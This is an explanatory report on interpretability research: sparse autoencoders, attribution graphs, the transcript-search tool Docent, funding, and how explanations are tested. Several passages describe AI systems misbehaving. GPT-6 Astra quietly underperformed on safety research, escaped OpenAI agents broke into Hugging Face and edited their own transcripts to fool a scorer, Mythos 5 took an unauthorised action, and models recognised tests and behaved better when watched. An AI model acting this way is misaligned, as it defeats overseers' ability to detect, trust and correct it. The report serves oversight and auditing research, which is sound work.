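A language model processes text in layers. For each word or word fragment, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list seldom has one clear meaning, because it can be high in several unrelated contexts. A likely explanation is superposition, which means that a model can store more concepts than an activation has numbers if each concept is a pattern across many of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start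 from this explanation and look for the patterns with a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic was developing the same method at about the same time.

The autoencoder first encodes an activation x as a list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each row of W is the pattern for one feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, which switches those features off. The autoencoder then decodes the list by multiplying each pattern by its feature's strength and adding up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W and b to make this total as small as possible:

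‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours using few features, and α sets the penalty's weight. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly.

In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, x = (4, 4), and an autoencoder has three patterns: (1, 0) for "Texas", (0, 1) for "city" and (0.6, 0.8) for "city in Texas". Their offsets are −4, −4 and 0. The encoder gives them strengths of 0, 0 and 5.6, so only "city in Texas" is active. The decoder returns 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 4.48), and the squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. If α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8 and the total is 3.44.

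"Texas" and "city" at a strength of 4 each would reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty would be 4, so training favours the single feature. With α set to 0.1, the loss would be 1.2 for the single feature and 0.8 for the pair, so training would favour the pair. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same activation, and which one the researchers get depends on the α they choose.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied small models, with 512 or 1,024 numbers per activation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei says Anthropic later found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million could be about 3% of them.

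Nobody can label that many features by hand, so a language model does it. It reads passages where the feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In one layer that Cunningham and colleagues examined, a feature described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which makes that description useless. On average, the features scored higher than single neurons and older statistical methods in the early layers, but barely higher in the last layer.

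Researchers can also change a feature and see how the model's output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature for apostrophes, the main effect was making the model less likely to write "s" next. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

### Tracing an answer through the features

An attribution graph explains a single answer by showing how features connect. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

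To draw such a graph, researchers first replace the model's main processing blocks with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a block's output from its input. They run the question through this substitute model and list the active features. They also hold fixed the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, so that the effects of different features simply add up. For each pair of connected features they calculate

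contribution = strength of the earlier feature × its connection to the later one

Finally, they delete the weakest links and group similar features, because the full graph is too large to read.

Suppose the "Texas" feature has a strength of 5 and a connection of 0.6 to "Austin", so it contributes 3. "Capital" contributes 2, a direct link from "Dallas" contributes 1, and activity that the features fail to reproduce contributes 0.5. "Texas" therefore supplies 46% of the total of 6.5. This suggests that the model worked out the state first, with some help from a direct association between the two cities. Switching off "Texas" should cut the total to 3.5, which researchers can test. When Anthropic replaced the Texas features with California ones in a real model, the answer changed to Sacramento.

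Each graph explains only one answer. Anthropic's team said in 2025 that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The method works best on short questions, and an agent that works for hours on a hacking task produces far more text than anyone could trace this way.

Features can still explain some behaviour that matters for safety. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to a feature linked to refusal, which worked with features that detect harm to keep the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

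In this experiment, the model wrote only the letter of the wrong option, so a transcript alone would not have explained the error. The case resembles OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, though the company never found the exact cause. But a two-option question is much easier to analyze than a long programming task.

### Searching what agents wrote

Transcript analysis can handle longer tasks. The nonprofit Transluce released one program for this, Docent, in 2025. A user loads logs, such as those from AISI's Inspect framework, and types a question like "Did the agent look for the solution outside the task?" A language model reads every transcript and marks passages that seem to match. The software then groups these passages by theme, so the user sees perhaps a dozen kinds of shortcut rather than hundreds of incidents. The user reads examples from each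 group and, if necessary, rewords the question and searches again.

Suppose agents cheated in 390 of the 3,900 runs in the earlier hacking evaluation. If the language model catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs, it will flag about 527 runs, a third of them by mistake. At 15 minutes each, a person could check the flagged runs in 132 hours, compared with 975 hours for the full set, but would miss the 39 cases of cheating that the model didn't flag.

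Rare behaviour is harder to find. If agents did something dangerous in only 4 of the 3,900 runs, the same search would probably find 3 or 4 of those runs, along with about 195 false alarms, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss the real cases.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. The agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts because they expected a scoring program to read them. METR found successful small edits in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better edits that it had missed.

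Henry found that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions interpretability. METR could not even query the main model involved. Henry concludes that no one examined the model's internals, which does not mean that no one could have, though he accepts that the tools for interpreting such a long incident are immature.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running at the time. If this estimate is right, it suggests that running a fairly simple monitor all the time could have prevented more harm than using a sophisticated tool to investigate afterwards.

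### Who builds the tools and who pays

AI companies and investors provide most of the money for studying how models work internally, though few publish amounts. *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff do this work. At $600,000 each, the rough figure used earlier, they would cost $60 million to $120 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every two and a half to five days.

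The companies also give tools away. In 2024 Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents the release as a way around the high cost that had kept most such research inside industry. Training the autoencoders took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Storing that much data at a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte would cost about $450,000 a month, which few university groups could pay.

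Anthropic has released code and trained tools for popular open models. A recent one is the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. It needs only one linear calculation per layer, and anyone can try it in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals. Outsiders can use these tools only on models whose weights are public, so they can't check Claude or Gemini without the developer's permission.

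Goodfire, the best-known interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Investors presumably expect customers to pay for the tools, and customers are more likely to pay for finding faults in a commercial model than for detecting deception. If OpenAI bought the company, outside researchers and rival developers could lose an independent supplier.

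The main shared facility for universities is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which the US National Science Foundation supported with $9 million in 2024. It runs large open models on its own computers. Researchers elsewhere send it instructions to record or change activations during a run, and get back the results without owning the chips. The grant is less than a twentieth of what Goodfire raised in those two rounds, even though one facility can serve many research groups.

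### Amodei's race against capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that our understanding of AI models has to catch up with their capabilities. Nobody designs a model's inner workings, so developers can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour, and a deceptive model could pass tests that only examine its behaviour. Amodei wants a tool like a medical scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses in safeguards.

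He was willing to bet that such a scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. To close the gap, he asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability and encouraged academics to join the work. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, but not to require scans that nobody yet knew how to do. He also supported strict controls on AI chip exports to China, so that democracies could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on understanding their models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

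The export controls step is the weakest. A national lead gives companies more time only if they choose to slow down, and American companies also race each other. Anthropic also benefits commercially from weaker Chinese competition, although this doesn't make the argument wrong. The first part of the case is much stronger. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that the race has become harder since Amodei wrote.

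His 2027 goal is also hard to check. A company can count the problems its tools detect, but it would also have to count the ones nobody has found to know whether its tools detect most of them. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by planting a problem and seeing who finds it.

### A planted fault and some real ones

Amodei describes an exercise from early 2025 in which a team at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four other teams then had to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it questions.

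Three successes out of four give a 95% Wilson interval of about 30% to 95%, so the success rate is very uncertain. The exercise also can't separate the value of interpretability from the value of the training data, where a good search can reveal a planted fault. Amodei says some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But the result is better evidence that auditors need deep access than that they need any particular tool.

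*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that partly answers the second objection. One copy of a model describes an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed agents without it and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

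Anthropic also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed these with other methods. So interpretability can sometimes reveal what a written record leaves out. However, Anthropic was checking its own model with its own tool, and the evidence consists of case studies, so there is no estimate of how many such cases the tool missed.

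In an earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often on some tests. Its original scores had therefore made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names this work as an influence on his own team in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

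Nanda's team had already tried to find out whether sparse autoencoders were worth the resources they required. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported comparing the autoencoders with a linear probe on a practical task, detecting users who ask a model for help with something harmful. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

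The team trained both tools on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful requests used new tricks to get around safeguards, and some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful-sounding text into capitals. The researchers had expected autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

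Given a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the linear probe ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature was enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Combinations of about 20 features worked well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

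The trouble arose partly because the autoencoders discarded useful information. A probe given only their reconstructions did worse than one given the original activations. The team could not tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. One feature that separated the two groups well turned out to detect question marks, which showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before training the probe, so the probe's excellent result was partly due to the autoencoders, even though it outperformed them. Other researchers had found comparable flaws with simpler methods.

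Autoencoders did even worse in a similar comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, including a benchmark for making a model reply in a chosen language. A method that changed activations directly scored 84.5, while the version that worked through autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods changed different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

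In 2025, Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team announced a move away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

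These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders, an expensive tool, but not against looking inside models. The linear probe also reads activations, and it needs little enough compute to run on every request. But it can't find problems that nobody has thought to collect examples of. Sparse autoencoders might still help find those, and planted faults are the fairest test of whether they do.

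### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to pursue a long-term plan to understand models completely by breaking them into parts. It now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are to catch misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in writing and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

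One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes transcript analysis less useful and tools that read activations more valuable. The team has also had to investigate real incidents, including Mythos 5's unauthorised action on the internet during AISI's hacking tests. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so Anthropic needs better ways to predict what its training will do.

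The update is good evidence that Anthropic finds the tools useful, since a company with many urgent safety problems would otherwise probably give the staff other work. It is also a retreat from the ambition in Amodei's essay. A team that looks for particular problems may prevent a lot of harm, but it won't necessarily produce a scan that finds most problems in any model.

### No agreed test of a true explanation

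Buyers want to know how often a tool's explanations are right, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the results with. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore separate four questions that people often confuse: whether the method recovers a structure that is really there, whether the label predicts when the feature is active, whether the model uses the feature in its computation, and whether the feature is useful for some task. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

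Labels are the easiest to test, but a high score can mislead. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, autoencoders trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, sometimes scored about as well as autoencoders trained on real models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to the autoencoders themselves by comparing trained ones with random baselines.

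Changing a feature is a stronger test, though it can mislead too. Suppose a model has a component A that records whether a sentence is positive (+1) or negative (−1) but has no effect on the answer. A second component, B, would affect the answer but normally stays at 0. A researcher thinks the model uses the combined direction (1, 1) to represent sentiment, and copies the value along it from a positive sentence into a negative one. The negative sentence's activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). B is now active and the answer changes, which seems to confirm the theory even though B was 0 for both original sentences and played no part in the model's original answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a real experiment from 2024 with this flaw.

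The opposite error is also possible. If a model has two routes to the same answer, switching off one may change nothing, even though the model normally uses it. A feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present because a more specific feature covers it. For example, a "city" feature might not activate for Dallas if there is a "Dallas" feature. An inactive "deception" feature therefore doesn't prove that a model is being honest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, lists more such problems.

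Experimenters create the features in artificial data, so they can check a tool's results against a known answer, which real models lack. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of 128 known features when it could keep 20 active at a time, but only 23.4% when it could keep 50. Nobody knows the right setting in advance for a real model.

Planting facts in real models is a promising compromise. In the program-repair example, an evaluator might want to know whether a tool can distinguish repairs the model worked out from repairs it memorized. A developer could train 20 copies of a model, show the correct repairs to 10 of them, and ask the tool's users to judge whether each copy had seen the repairs. Users who guessed at random for each copy would get 16 or more right less than 1% of the time. The test would give buyers an error rate for one important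 question, though it wouldn't prove that every explanation from the tool was true. Training the copies would take computing power and access to the model's weights, so for the most capable models, only their developers could run the test or let someone else do it.
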